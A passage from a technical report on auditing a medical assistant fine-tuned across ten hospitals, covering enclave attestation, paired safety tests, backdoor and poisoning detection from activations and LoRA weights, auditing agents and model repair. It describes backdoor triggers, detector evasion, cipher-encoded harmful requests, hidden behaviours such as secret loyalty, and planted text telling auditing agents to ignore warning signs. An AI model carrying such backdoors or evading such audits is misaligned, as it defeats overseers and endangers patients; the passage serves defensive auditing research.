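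Google already runs a language model over private text in a related system. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how devices upload encrypted data to attested servers, and the servers analyze it and apply differential privacy to everything they release. In an example from USENIX conference slides, a model sorts private transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings, and the analyst receives only noisy counts, which apparently do not reveal a rare topic such as an alien encounter.

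Hiding rare topics protects people but could also hide poisoned records, so an auditor should name the categories in advance instead of waiting for unusual ones to emerge. If the program counts each patient at most once, noise with a standard deviation of about 3 is enough for ε = 0.5. Suppose one hospital holds 250 poisoned letters from different patients, and the filter catches them all but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary letters. Nine hospitals would report about 100 flagged patients each, and the tenth about 350. A single total for all ten would be much less informative, because nobody would know how many false alarms to expect.

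Other systems attest what happens on the data holder's own machine. *ExclaveFL* (2024) describes hardware-backed evidence of each step that transforms the data. An auditor can use this evidence to check claims, such as that a data provider sanitised its records. Training took less than 12% longer than without protection. Daly and colleagues also mention Intel's OpenFL, which runs client code in enclaves so that the server can check which program produced an update before merging it, partly to prevent poisoning. Hospitals might prefer this arrangement because their records would stay on site, but a dishonest hospital would have physical control of the hardware meant to verify its conduct.

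In either arrangement, a false letter that looks ordinary would still pass the filter.

### Attesting a safety test

The same hardware can attest the test of a finished model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a model provider who won't reveal the weights and an auditor who won't reveal the test. A regulator agrees the test with the auditor, and users want to know that the model answering them is the one that took it. The protocol has three stages:

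1. Preparation, which is optional: the provider sends the encrypted model to an enclave, which makes a smaller copy by storing each weight with fewer bits. The enclave signs a statement that links the digests of the two versions.
2. Audit: the provider and the auditor each check the attestation of a new enclave. The provider then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test, publishes a single overall result, and signs a statement that ties the result to the digests of the model and the test.
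3. Use: another enclave loads the model and shuts down if its digest isn't the one in the published statements. With each answer, the user receives a signed statement that links the question, the answer, the model and the audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on CPUs. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stored at 4 bits per weight, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, including attempts to provoke toxic answers). For comparison, they ran the same tests on machines without an enclave, including a GPU that ran the model at 16 bits.

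| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | Ordinary, 4 CPU cores | Ordinary, 8 CPU cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Dollars per 100,000 tokens | 5.80 | 2.61 | 3.01 | 0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's introduction and conclusion give 21.7 times, but that figure compares a CPU without the enclave to the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from using a CPU instead of a GPU. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it required a larger machine. It slowed the model by only about 10%.

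Even the higher figure would be affordable for a single audit. Testing the hospitals' claim about the model's behaviour takes 2,000 harmful requests and about 3,000 test letters. If the answers average 300 tokens, the model would write 1.5 million tokens, which would cost about $87 in the enclave and $2 on the GPU. One enclave would take more than nine days, but ten could finish in a day.

The 4-bit copy is a bigger problem, because the preparation stage shows that it came from the full model but not that the two behave alike. In this test, the 4-bit model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit model on the GPU, although Schnabl and colleagues attribute some of the gap to different limits on input length. The toxicity rates were close, but 2.4% of 500 prompts is only 12 toxic answers, too few to rule out a difference of a percentage point or two. If the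 doctors will use the 16-bit assistant, the auditor should test that version.

The hospitals' auditor will receive the adapter anyway, so the last stage would help most. It would give direct evidence for the service claim, which otherwise depends on the contractor's word that it hasn't swapped the model. The hospitals would also need the measured program to include the assistant's instructions and filters, because the contractor could change the answers by editing those without changing the weights.

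### Pilots between real organisations

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports a 2024 pilot of this kind of evaluation on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran the pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The organisations used harmless substitutes for their secrets, with GPT-2 in place of an Anthropic model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions.

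A researcher wrote the evaluation using invented data in the same format as the real files. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the program before the enclave received those files. Creating, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, but moving the files, running the program and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. Some participants found the technical detail excessive and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

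OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later pilot with a proprietary model and unreleased prompts. The auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in GPU enclaves on Google's cloud. Some of the prompts came from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. The post gives no scores or costs, and it is OpenMined's account of its own software, PySyft. NIST has since described a collaboration with OpenMined that will use PySyft for evaluations and inform voluntary standards.

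Both pilots examined a model's answers, not its training data. But a hospital's archive could replace the confidential questions, and an auditor's program could examine it under the same approval process. This is a modest inference, since the enclave would treat patient records like any other confidential file.

### Whether a whole fine-tuning run fits

Jin and colleagues designed AFTune's spot checks on the assumption that a whole fine-tuning run can't fit inside trusted hardware. They say that enclaves have too little memory and slow computation down, and that many specialised training chips don't support them. In their test, training a small image model entirely inside an enclave took 210.7 seconds instead of 6.8, or 31 times as long. Larger language models didn't fit in the enclave's memory.

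Those limits apply mainly to CPU enclaves. Asad and Grunseid measured eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs with the protection on and off and found much smaller losses:

- Well-configured language models answered questions 1% to 3% more slowly.
- Training across all eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower. The two models they trained had 41 and about 43 billion parameters.
- Badly configured software lost 30% to 40% when answering questions.

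The GPU computes at almost full speed. The delays come from encrypting its communication with the CPU and other GPUs. Each command the CPU sends takes about 12 microseconds longer, so a program that sends many small commands slows down most. In one synthetic test, sending 181 commands separately made each step 2.41 times as long, while bundling them made it only 1.04 times as long.

*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports larger losses with the same software on two GPUs of that generation, about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the faster B300. It also finds that the GPU's own computation barely slows. Given these larger losses, the hospitals should time their own program before relying on the lowest figures. Asad and Grunseid, who wrote the paper, work for Confidential.ai. They measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

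The claim that a training run won't fit in trusted hardware seems out of date for the hospitals' assistant. The base model takes up 16 gigabytes, and a B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. Full fine-tuning typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so it would take about 128 gigabytes plus working space, and an adapter needs far less. Protecting the whole run might add less training time than recording it for spot checks, since AFTune's recording added 18% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. But the two measurements come from different machines, and Asad and Grunseid's summary gives no figure for training on a single GPU.

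Jin and colleagues' objection is stronger for models too large for one machine. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines, but they expect it to be harder to protect. Support also varies among chips. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, Google has announced a protected version of its AI chip, partly for companies that want to fine-tune on private data, but hasn't published important security details.

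### Trust in the chip maker

The signature on an attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip maker's protection of its keys and design. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but each additional enclave holds another copy of the model and the test, and a single flawed enclave can leak both. The hospitals could reasonably repeat a safety test on two makes of hardware, but they should be more reluctant to repeat training, because each enclave would then hold a copy of the patients' records.

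According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), Apple is moving some of its private AI processing to Google's cloud. Apple requires that any component that could be exploited to steal user data have its software attested through at least two independent vendors. It also keeps a permanent ledger of the machines so that nobody can secretly add one.

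Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in trusted hardware and the systems built on it. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026), Google employees report that an insider could have used indirect signals from the company's platform to get around its differential privacy.

NVIDIA disables precise timers and profiling tools in the protected mode so that they can't leak information. Google's access policies set a minimum firmware version, so machines without the required updates can't get the data. But updating the firmware can't undo an earlier leak, and a newly discovered flaw could cast doubt on attestations that were already signed. The hospitals' audit report should therefore record the exact hardware and firmware, so that later readers can check them against known flaws.

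Cryptography can reduce the dependence on hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines trusted hardware with secure aggregation. This would have a drawback for the hospitals, because a program that receives only sums can't read a letter to see whether it is harmful.

### Trust in the people who read the code

Publishing a program helps only if someone competent reads it. Daly and colleagues include a short example program to show how their interface works. It adds up a number from each selected upload, adds a random whole number between −10 and 10, and releases the result. It doesn't limit how much one person can add to the total, so a contribution of 1,000 would be obvious despite the noise. The example isn't meant for real use, but the hardware would attest it just as it would a program with sound privacy protection.

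Companies have begun to pay for outside review. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has published a tamper-proof record of the server software for its private AI service, along with the results of an independent audit. Apple plans to publish all the software for its own service and give researchers access to live machines.

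The hospitals' training program might be short enough for one person to read in a day, but the operating system, GPU driver and training library beneath it are too large for the auditor to review in full. For those, the auditor will have to rely on widely used versions that others have examined. The auditor should read the contractor's own code line by line, build it independently, and pay particular attention to anything it loads while running. This review has to happen before the hospitals upload any records, because the access policy attached to an upload fixes which program may read it.

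## Testing the finished model without its training data

An attestation can show which program trained the hospitals' assistant, but the auditor has to test the assistant to check the claim about its behaviour. Some tests need only the model's answers. Others compare its weights and internal activity with the base model's, which requires white-box access. The strongest published audits also use the training data, and an experiment with AI auditing agents roughly measures how much an auditor loses without it.

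### Asking the same questions before and after fine-tuning

The auditor can compare the base model and the assistant more precisely by giving both the same requests. Suppose the base model gives harmful answers to 100 of the 2,000 requests (5%) and the assistant to 120 (6%). This rise of one percentage point is within the two points that the behaviour claim allows. But if the auditor had used different requests for each model, the 95% upper limit on the rise would be about 2.2 points, too high to confirm the claim.

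With the same requests, the auditor can see which answers changed. If 60 became harmful and 40 became safe, the standard error of the rise is

√(60 + 40 − (60 − 40)² / 2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.005

or half a percentage point. The upper limit is then 1 + 1.645 × 0.5 ≈ 1.8 points, and the assistant passes.

The questions themselves need checking. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out the harmful questions in one of their four sources. When the team checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand, they agreed with 78. Another source, XSTest, also contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, but the team left the safe ones out. The hospitals' auditor should include some questions like these, because a doctor may have a good reason to ask what dose of a drug is fatal.

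Automatic graders can misjudge answers that make no sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues checked the coherence of each answer by measuring its perplexity with GPT-2. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, Llama Guard reported a higher harmfulness rate as perplexity rose. An auditor can use a similar check to pick out the answers that a person should read. The auditor should also keep the service's randomness setting, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite work in which changing it substantially affected safety scores.

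### What a test without failures establishes

The auditor's dose test uses about 3,000 letters because of a short calculation. If the assistant writes a dangerous dose in a share p of letters, the chance that n independent letters contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the largest p that would still give a clean test 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

If a model has no failures on 3,000 random prompts, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only for prompts of the same kind. If 2% of the test notes are about children, only 60 of the 3,000 letters are, and no failures among those 60 would put the failure rate for children below about 5%. To get the 0.1% limit for children too, an auditor needs 3,000 letters about children.

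The limit also depends on the grader, and rises to 0.125% if the grader misses one dangerous dose in five. Since the auditor can't see patients' notes, either the test has to use invented ones or the hospitals' own doctors have to run it on real notes and grade the letters. If the invented notes are tidier than real ones, a clean result on them is only weak evidence of how the model handles real notes.

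### Why random prompts miss a trigger

Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in one in 100,000 ordinary sets of notes. A test with 3,000 sets has a 97% chance of missing it, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time. Guessing an arbitrary trigger phrase is impractical, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) likewise notes that testing a list of candidate triggers works only if the list includes something close to the real one.

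Even the right trigger may not reveal a backdoor on the first try. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to bring up a secret topic only after a trigger. A single question with the trigger revealed the topic less reliably than 20 questions did.

Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can find by querying the model. The proof assumes that the trainer can set the weights however it likes, so it is more relevant to the contractor than to a hospital that only poisons its letters.

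An auditor with the model's weights can search for a trigger instead of guessing. Goel and colleagues describe competitions in which contestants knew the bad output and looked for the input that caused it. Methods that adjust the input step by step often worked well. The hospitals' auditor could choose an output, such as ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, and search for text that makes the assistant produce it. But this search finds only harms the auditor has already thought of.

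### Reading fine-tuning traces from activations

Comparing the inside of the assistant with the inside of the base model doesn't require a guess about either the trigger or the harm. As a model reads a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations as follows:

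1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At the middle layer, they recorded the activations h for each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference between the models. For token position j, this gives δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before).
3. To turn δⱼ into words, they inserted a multiple of it at the last token of a simple prompt and noted which tokens the model predicted next.
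4. They also added a multiple of δⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday questions. This pushed its answers towards the subject and style of the fine-tuning data.

In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the third step produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". In the fourth step, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the same model advised taking more risk for higher returns.

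Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out why 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, had been fine-tuned. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation results. The first agent gave a mostly complete description for 30% of the models, and the second did so for 1%.

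The test set contained six models trained on harmful advice, including some trained on bad medical advice, which is close to one of the hospitals' worries. For three of the six, the agent reliably detected the bad training data or the resulting behaviour from the activation results alone, without asking the models anything.

However, these models were unusually easy to interpret because all of a model's fine-tuning examples shared a subject, so the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time, even on unrelated text. The traces became much weaker when Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text for every ten training examples. With equal amounts of the two, the agents mostly failed to identify even the subject. Broad training for chat left little or no trace.

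The hospitals' letters also share a subject, so the method would probably show that the assistant was trained on discharge letters, which the auditor already knows. If 250 of the 100,000 letters were written to create a backdoor, their effect on the results would probably be too small to notice. The method seems better suited to finding widespread problems, such as a large share of letters recommending the same unsuitable drug. It can also produce text that resembles the training data, so the hospitals should allow it only under the confidentiality rules for health data or after differentially private training, whose privacy guarantee holds under any later analysis.

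### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel and colleagues tried to make the fine-tuned model itself explain what fine-tuning had changed. Their method uses a second adapter, which works like this:

1. The researchers fine-tune many copies of the base model, each with a different known change, such as a secret interest in basketball.
2. They train one extra adapter that fits all these copies. With the adapter switched on, each copy should answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.
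3. They switch on the same adapter in a fine-tuned model it has never met, and ask the question again.

If Mᵢ is the i-th copy, yᵢ the correct answer for it and q the question, the adapter A minimises the average loss

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(Mᵢ with A, q, yᵢ)

In the main test, each copy mentioned its secret topic only when the user's message began with a code whose first three digits acted as the trigger. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 by how close they came to the true topic. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the model was asked about its training without it.

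The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, scoring 4.66 and 4.58 depending on the character's position, even though its training had included no triggers of that kind. It also worked on copies with larger adapters than those it had trained on.

The adapter trained to reveal secret topics failed on a different kind of change. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to report the headline behind a set of news stories that a model had learned. This headline adapter scored 4.22 on headlines but 1.22 on secret topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. A topic adapter might therefore be no use for finding a dangerous dose. The hospitals' auditor would need thousands of example models with faults like the ones that worry the hospitals. The contractor could make them from invented letters, but nobody knows how well the resulting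 adapter would detect a fault missing from those examples.

The method also couldn't identify triggers. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code, but the adapters got none of 100 codes right in any of five models, about what random guessing would achieve. The researchers suggest that finding a trigger may be much harder than finding the behaviour it unlocks. For example, a program might output "yes" only when a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it may output "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so could be practically impossible. The researchers call this partly speculation. A trigger that a model learned from examples may well be easier to find.

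An auditor who knows the behaviour but not its trigger can still act. If the adapter's output indicated that the assistant had learned to recommend one company's drug, the auditor could test the assistant on letters about the conditions the drug treats and ask the hospitals to search their records for the drug.

### Detecting backdoored adapters from their weights

Other methods examine the adapter's weights without running the model. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained neural networks to tell them apart. For each layer, the detector multiplies the thin matrices B and A to get the full weight change BA. It then stacks the changes from all the layers and classifies the result, treating each layer like a colour channel in an image.

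PEFTGuard was right at least 98% of the time, and often every time, on attacks like those in its training set. It needed few examples, reaching 97% accuracy with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200. It did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Sun and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger on a news-sorting task: a fixed sentence, a rare word such as "cf", an unusual sentence structure, and a rewrite in biblical style. The table gives the percentage of adapters that PEFTGuard classified correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

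| Detector trained on | Fixed sentence | Rare word | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98 | 54 | 54 | 64 |
| Rare word | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Sentence structure | 61 | 57 | 99 | 95 |
| Biblical style | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The three other attacks | 93 | 90 | 91 | 95 |

The last row shows that variety in the training examples helps a lot, though some of the improvement may come from a training method that groups similar adapters together and from averaging three detectors. The unfamiliar attack was still one of four that the same team had set up on the same task. A detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters fell to 50% accuracy when tested on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training.

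Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use a much simpler detector. It relies mainly on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of several independent directions. A backdoor often teaches one simple link between a trigger and a response, so its effect should concentrate in few directions. If σ₁ is the largest of the r singular values, two of the measurements are

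concentration E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

entropy H = −Σⱼ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

An update with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, so it looks more suspicious than one with values 4, 3 and 3, which has a concentration of 0.4 and an entropy of 1.09. The other three measurements are the largest singular value σ₁, the overall size of the update, and how many extreme entries it has. The detector computes all five measurements for each of four matrices in one late layer and combines the 20 numbers in a logistic regression.

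The team fitted a separate detector for each of three model families, using 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones, and tested it on 50 of each. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly. With only 50 poisoned adapters in each test, the true miss rate could still be almost 6%, even for attacks of this kind. The poisoned test adapters used the same two types of trigger as the ones used to fit the detectors. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of their fine-tuning data, whereas 250 poisoned letters in the hospital case would make up only 0.25%.

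Results for the two most recent detectors conflict on which signals reveal a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that simple measurements of size perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the weakest signal, barely better than chance on its own, and that the strongest signal differed between model families. Each detector may therefore depend on how its developers trained their adapters, so a perfect score on one collection is weak evidence that a detector will work on adapters from elsewhere.

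Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Sun and colleagues found that random noise never got a backdoored adapter past PEFTGuard, but an attacker who had trained a copy of the detector could adjust the weights to evade it. In one test, 65% of the altered adapters passed as clean, the backdoor still worked 79% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't fall. Stronger changes got every adapter through but cut the backdoor's success to 46%. Sun and colleagues consider this a considerable setback for the attacker, but a backdoor that works almost half the time would still be serious in a medical assistant. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt, and they suggest that a more careful one could spread the harmful change over more directions.

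To use such a detector, the hospitals' auditor would need example adapters for the same base model. Both teams trained each adapter in one place without privacy noise, whereas the assistant's adapter merges ten hospitals' noisy updates. The contractor should therefore produce the examples by simulating the whole federation many times on public text, with and without backdoors. If the resulting detector flagged the assistant's adapter, that would justify a closer investigation, but a negative result would be only weak evidence that the adapter has no backdoor.

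### What an auditing agent loses without the data

The study by Egler and colleagues comes closest to measuring what data privacy costs an auditor. Their agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and scored risk from 0 to 10. The eight attacks, all on OpenAI models, were:

- two that taught the model to drop its refusals when it received a particular standing instruction
- two that hid harmful requests and answers in code, one by swapping letters and one by placing the message in the last words of lines of verse
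- one that taught it to write insecure computer code, which made it harmful more generally, and one that did the same behind a trigger
- one that mixed 1% of attack examples into ordinary data
- one that used only lists of numbers written by a harmful model

The five benign models were trained on everyday instructions, helpful answers, protein data, texts in Kashmiri and insecure code meant for teaching. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, and Egler and colleagues report over 1,400 audits in all. The table gives the share of audits of attack models that raised an alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of audits of benign models.

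| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data, one example at a time | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and the standard requests | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and a summary of the whole dataset | 43.7% | 51.1% |
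| Data, questions and requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, adapted requests and a summary | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of the previous row, plus a tool for running code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The main result of 56.2% therefore required full access to the dataset. Without it, the best result was 19.4%, about a third as high. At a 5% false-alarm rate, losing access cut the result by about half. These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of withholding the data, because Egler and colleagues didn't report a test that combined questions with the standard requests but withheld the data. The agent also had no access to weights or activations. Egler and colleagues expect that access would help, and the hospitals' auditor will have it.

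The data helped so much because it showed the agent what to ask. In one audit, the agent read three training examples, worked out the letter-swapping code, and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same code. The agent could also read the backdoored model's trigger directly from that model's training examples. Without the data, an agent would have to find the code and the trigger by luck.

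The exact percentages are unreliable. Each 1% false-alarm rate is based on 100 audits of only five benign models, so one extra false alarm can force a higher threshold. This probably explains why detection seemed to fall from 47.7% to 4.2% when a summary was added, then rise to 56.2% when the code tool was added. At a 5% false-alarm rate, detection was between 57% and 61% for all three sets of tools.

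The agent gave high risk scores to the model trained on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information. It could make the same mistake about a benign medical assistant, which is a particular concern for hospitals. Egler and colleagues also point out that a skilled auditor can get a benign model to give harmful answers, which makes it hard to tell whether fine-tuning caused them.

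When another agent reviewed ten audits and investigated further, detection with data and questions rose from 5.6% to 49.4% without any false alarms. One audit with those tools cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average, so ten audits would be affordable. A stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4 might do better, but Egler and colleagues expect that some attacks, such as triggers based on meaning instead of fixed words, could still get past an agent that can read the data.

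*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark of 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when an auditor asks directly. The auditing agent's most effective tools used other language models to generate many varied prompts. This is some encouragement for auditors who have no data, because these tools require no access to records or weights. By contrast, the agent used by Minder and colleagues did far better with activations than with prompts. The unusually readable test models that Minder and colleagues warned about may explain part of the difference.

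In AuditBench, models that had learned a behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, which are examples of the behaviour itself. Extra training against confessing made audits harder still. The hospitals' records pair notes with finished letters, which makes them demonstrations, so a model trained on poisoned records might be among the harder ones to audit. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often an agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

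### How often an alarm is right

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a company runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 1% of them are adversarial. At the best detection rate that Egler and colleagues report, an agent with the training data catches about 56 of the 100 attacks. It also raises 99 false alarms, 1% of the 9,900 benign jobs. About 36% of the 155 alarms are therefore real.

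As a formula, with π for the share of jobs that are adversarial, t for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

chance that an alarm is real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Without the data, the agent detects 19.4% of attacks, so it catches about 19 and still raises 99 false alarms, which means 16% of its alarms are real. If it can only ask the model questions, it catches one or two attacks, and about 1% of its alarms are real. The false-alarm rate could also be higher than 1%. Even if the 100 audits had been independent, one false alarm among them could mean a true rate of almost 5%, and they weren't independent because they covered the same five models. At 5%, the agent with full access would raise 495 false alarms while catching the same 56 attacks.

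The hospitals have only one model to judge, and no one can vouch for three of the hospitals, so the auditor might start by assuming a 10% chance that someone has attacked the model. The table shows how one audit would change that probability if the published rates applied.

| Audit | Chance of an attack after an alarm | Chance of an attack after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| With the data (56.2% detection) | 86% | 4.7% |
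| Without the data (19.4% detection) | 68% | 8.3% |

An alarm would be worth investigating with or without the training data. But without the data, a clean result would lower the auditor's suspicion only from 10% to 8.3%, which is hardly enough to change a decision about releasing the assistant.

The hospitals could regain some of the lost detection by letting the agent read the records inside each hospital or in trusted hardware. The agent could then test the assistant with what it learned and send the auditor only a risk score. As with a screening program, the auditor would have to confirm that the agent read the committed records. Egler and colleagues warn that an attacker could also plant examples telling the agent that the dataset is harmless and to ignore any sign to the contrary. Their own attempts to distract the agent failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

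## Tracing, repairing and withdrawing a model that fails

If the hospitals' assistant fails a test, the auditor knows what it did wrong but can't search the records for the cause. The joint company can still train the merged model to behave better, use the hospitals' updates to trace the failure to one hospital, or rebuild the assistant without that hospital. Training the merged model is the easiest option because it needs no data or logs from the hospitals.

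### Repairing the merged model

By their own account, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, were the first to show how malicious clients can make a federated language model unsafe. Their test federation had much the same design as that of Tao and colleagues, with three of the ten clients training on harmful requests with harmful answers, but the model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The coordinator then repaired the merged adapter in three steps:

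1. It had a language model write both harmful and ordinary requests.
2. The same model answered the ordinary requests directly. For the harmful ones, the coordinator added a warning that the request was dangerous and asked for a safe response.
3. The coordinator trained the merged adapter on 1,000 of these pairs for 500 steps.

The team tried three sources of examples: Mistral-7B-Instruct, the damaged model itself and an existing dataset. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that MD-Judge, a safety classifier, rated safe. Each row lists the honest clients' data, then the malicious clients' data.

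| Training data | No attack | Attack | Best of six robust merging rules | Repair, existing data | Repair, Mistral's data | Repair, model's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 66.2 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 44.2 | 84.2 | 72.9 |
| WildChat, BeaverTails | 43.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 82.1 | 57.7 |
| LMSYS-Chat, generated attack | 66.2 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 34.3 | 83.1 | 72.7 |
| WildChat, generated attack | 43.3 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 72.5 | 62.1 |

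According to the abstract, the attack cut safety by 70%, the merging rules recovered at most 4 percentage points, and repair recovered up to 69. But in the detailed results, the largest fall in the table is 55 points, the merging rules recover at most 5, and repair recovers up to 72. On a cruder measure based on detecting stock refusal phrases, one merging rule recovered 15 points.

Repair with Mistral's data made the model safer than it had been without an attack. The base model was a version of Llama 2 without chat training, so it had to learn most of its refusals from the clients' conversations. Even with no malicious clients, the same repair raised the WildChat score from 43.3% to 74.6%. The repair seems to teach refusals from scratch instead of undoing the attack. The hospitals' base model already refuses harmful requests, so they have less to gain from this repair.

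The repair had little effect on general usefulness. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of ten, scores changed by between −0.27 and +0.09 when the repair used Mistral's data, and fell by up to 0.41 when it used the model's own. But these scores don't show whether a repaired model would refuse a doctor's legitimate question about a fatal dose.

Ye and colleagues didn't test whether a hidden trigger survives the repair. Their attack affected harmful requests in general, so examples of proper refusals could correct the fault directly. A backdoored model already refuses such requests when the trigger is absent, so it has little to learn from these examples, and training on them may barely change how it responds to the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that long training on clean data nearly eliminated a backdoor. A repair might therefore weaken one, but the hospitals shouldn't assume that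 500 steps are enough.

Refusal training won't correct dangerous doses either. To correct them, the hospitals' pharmacists could invent notes and write correct letters to go with them. Training a privately trained adapter further on invented or public text uses none of the patients' privacy budget.

### Stopping a trigger before it spreads

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence against triggers. Like the probe of Tao and colleagues, it works during training and can't repair a finished model. In the experiments, 16 participants trained adapters on everyday instructions without a coordinator. In each of 24 rounds, every participant exchanged adapters with three neighbours and averaged those it received with its own.

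One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". Its neighbours never trained on a poisoned example, yet by the end they refused 48% to 63% of requests with that word, depending on the model and dataset. A backdoor like this could stop the hospitals' assistant from writing letters about a particular drug.

The defence, CHORUS, has each receiver run two tests before merging an adapter. In the first, the receiver gives the adapter a few worked examples, one of which pairs a request containing an arbitrary rare word with a refusal, and then a new request containing the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even if the rare word isn't the attacker's trigger. The receivers pool their scores and reject the adapter if most of them see refusals on more than 25% of prompts.

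The second test looks for a refusal the adapter has memorised. The receivers collect phrases that the adapter keeps producing, then measure how much more likely each phrase y becomes when the prompt contains an example of it:

M(y) = average of [log-probability of y with the example − log-probability of y without it]

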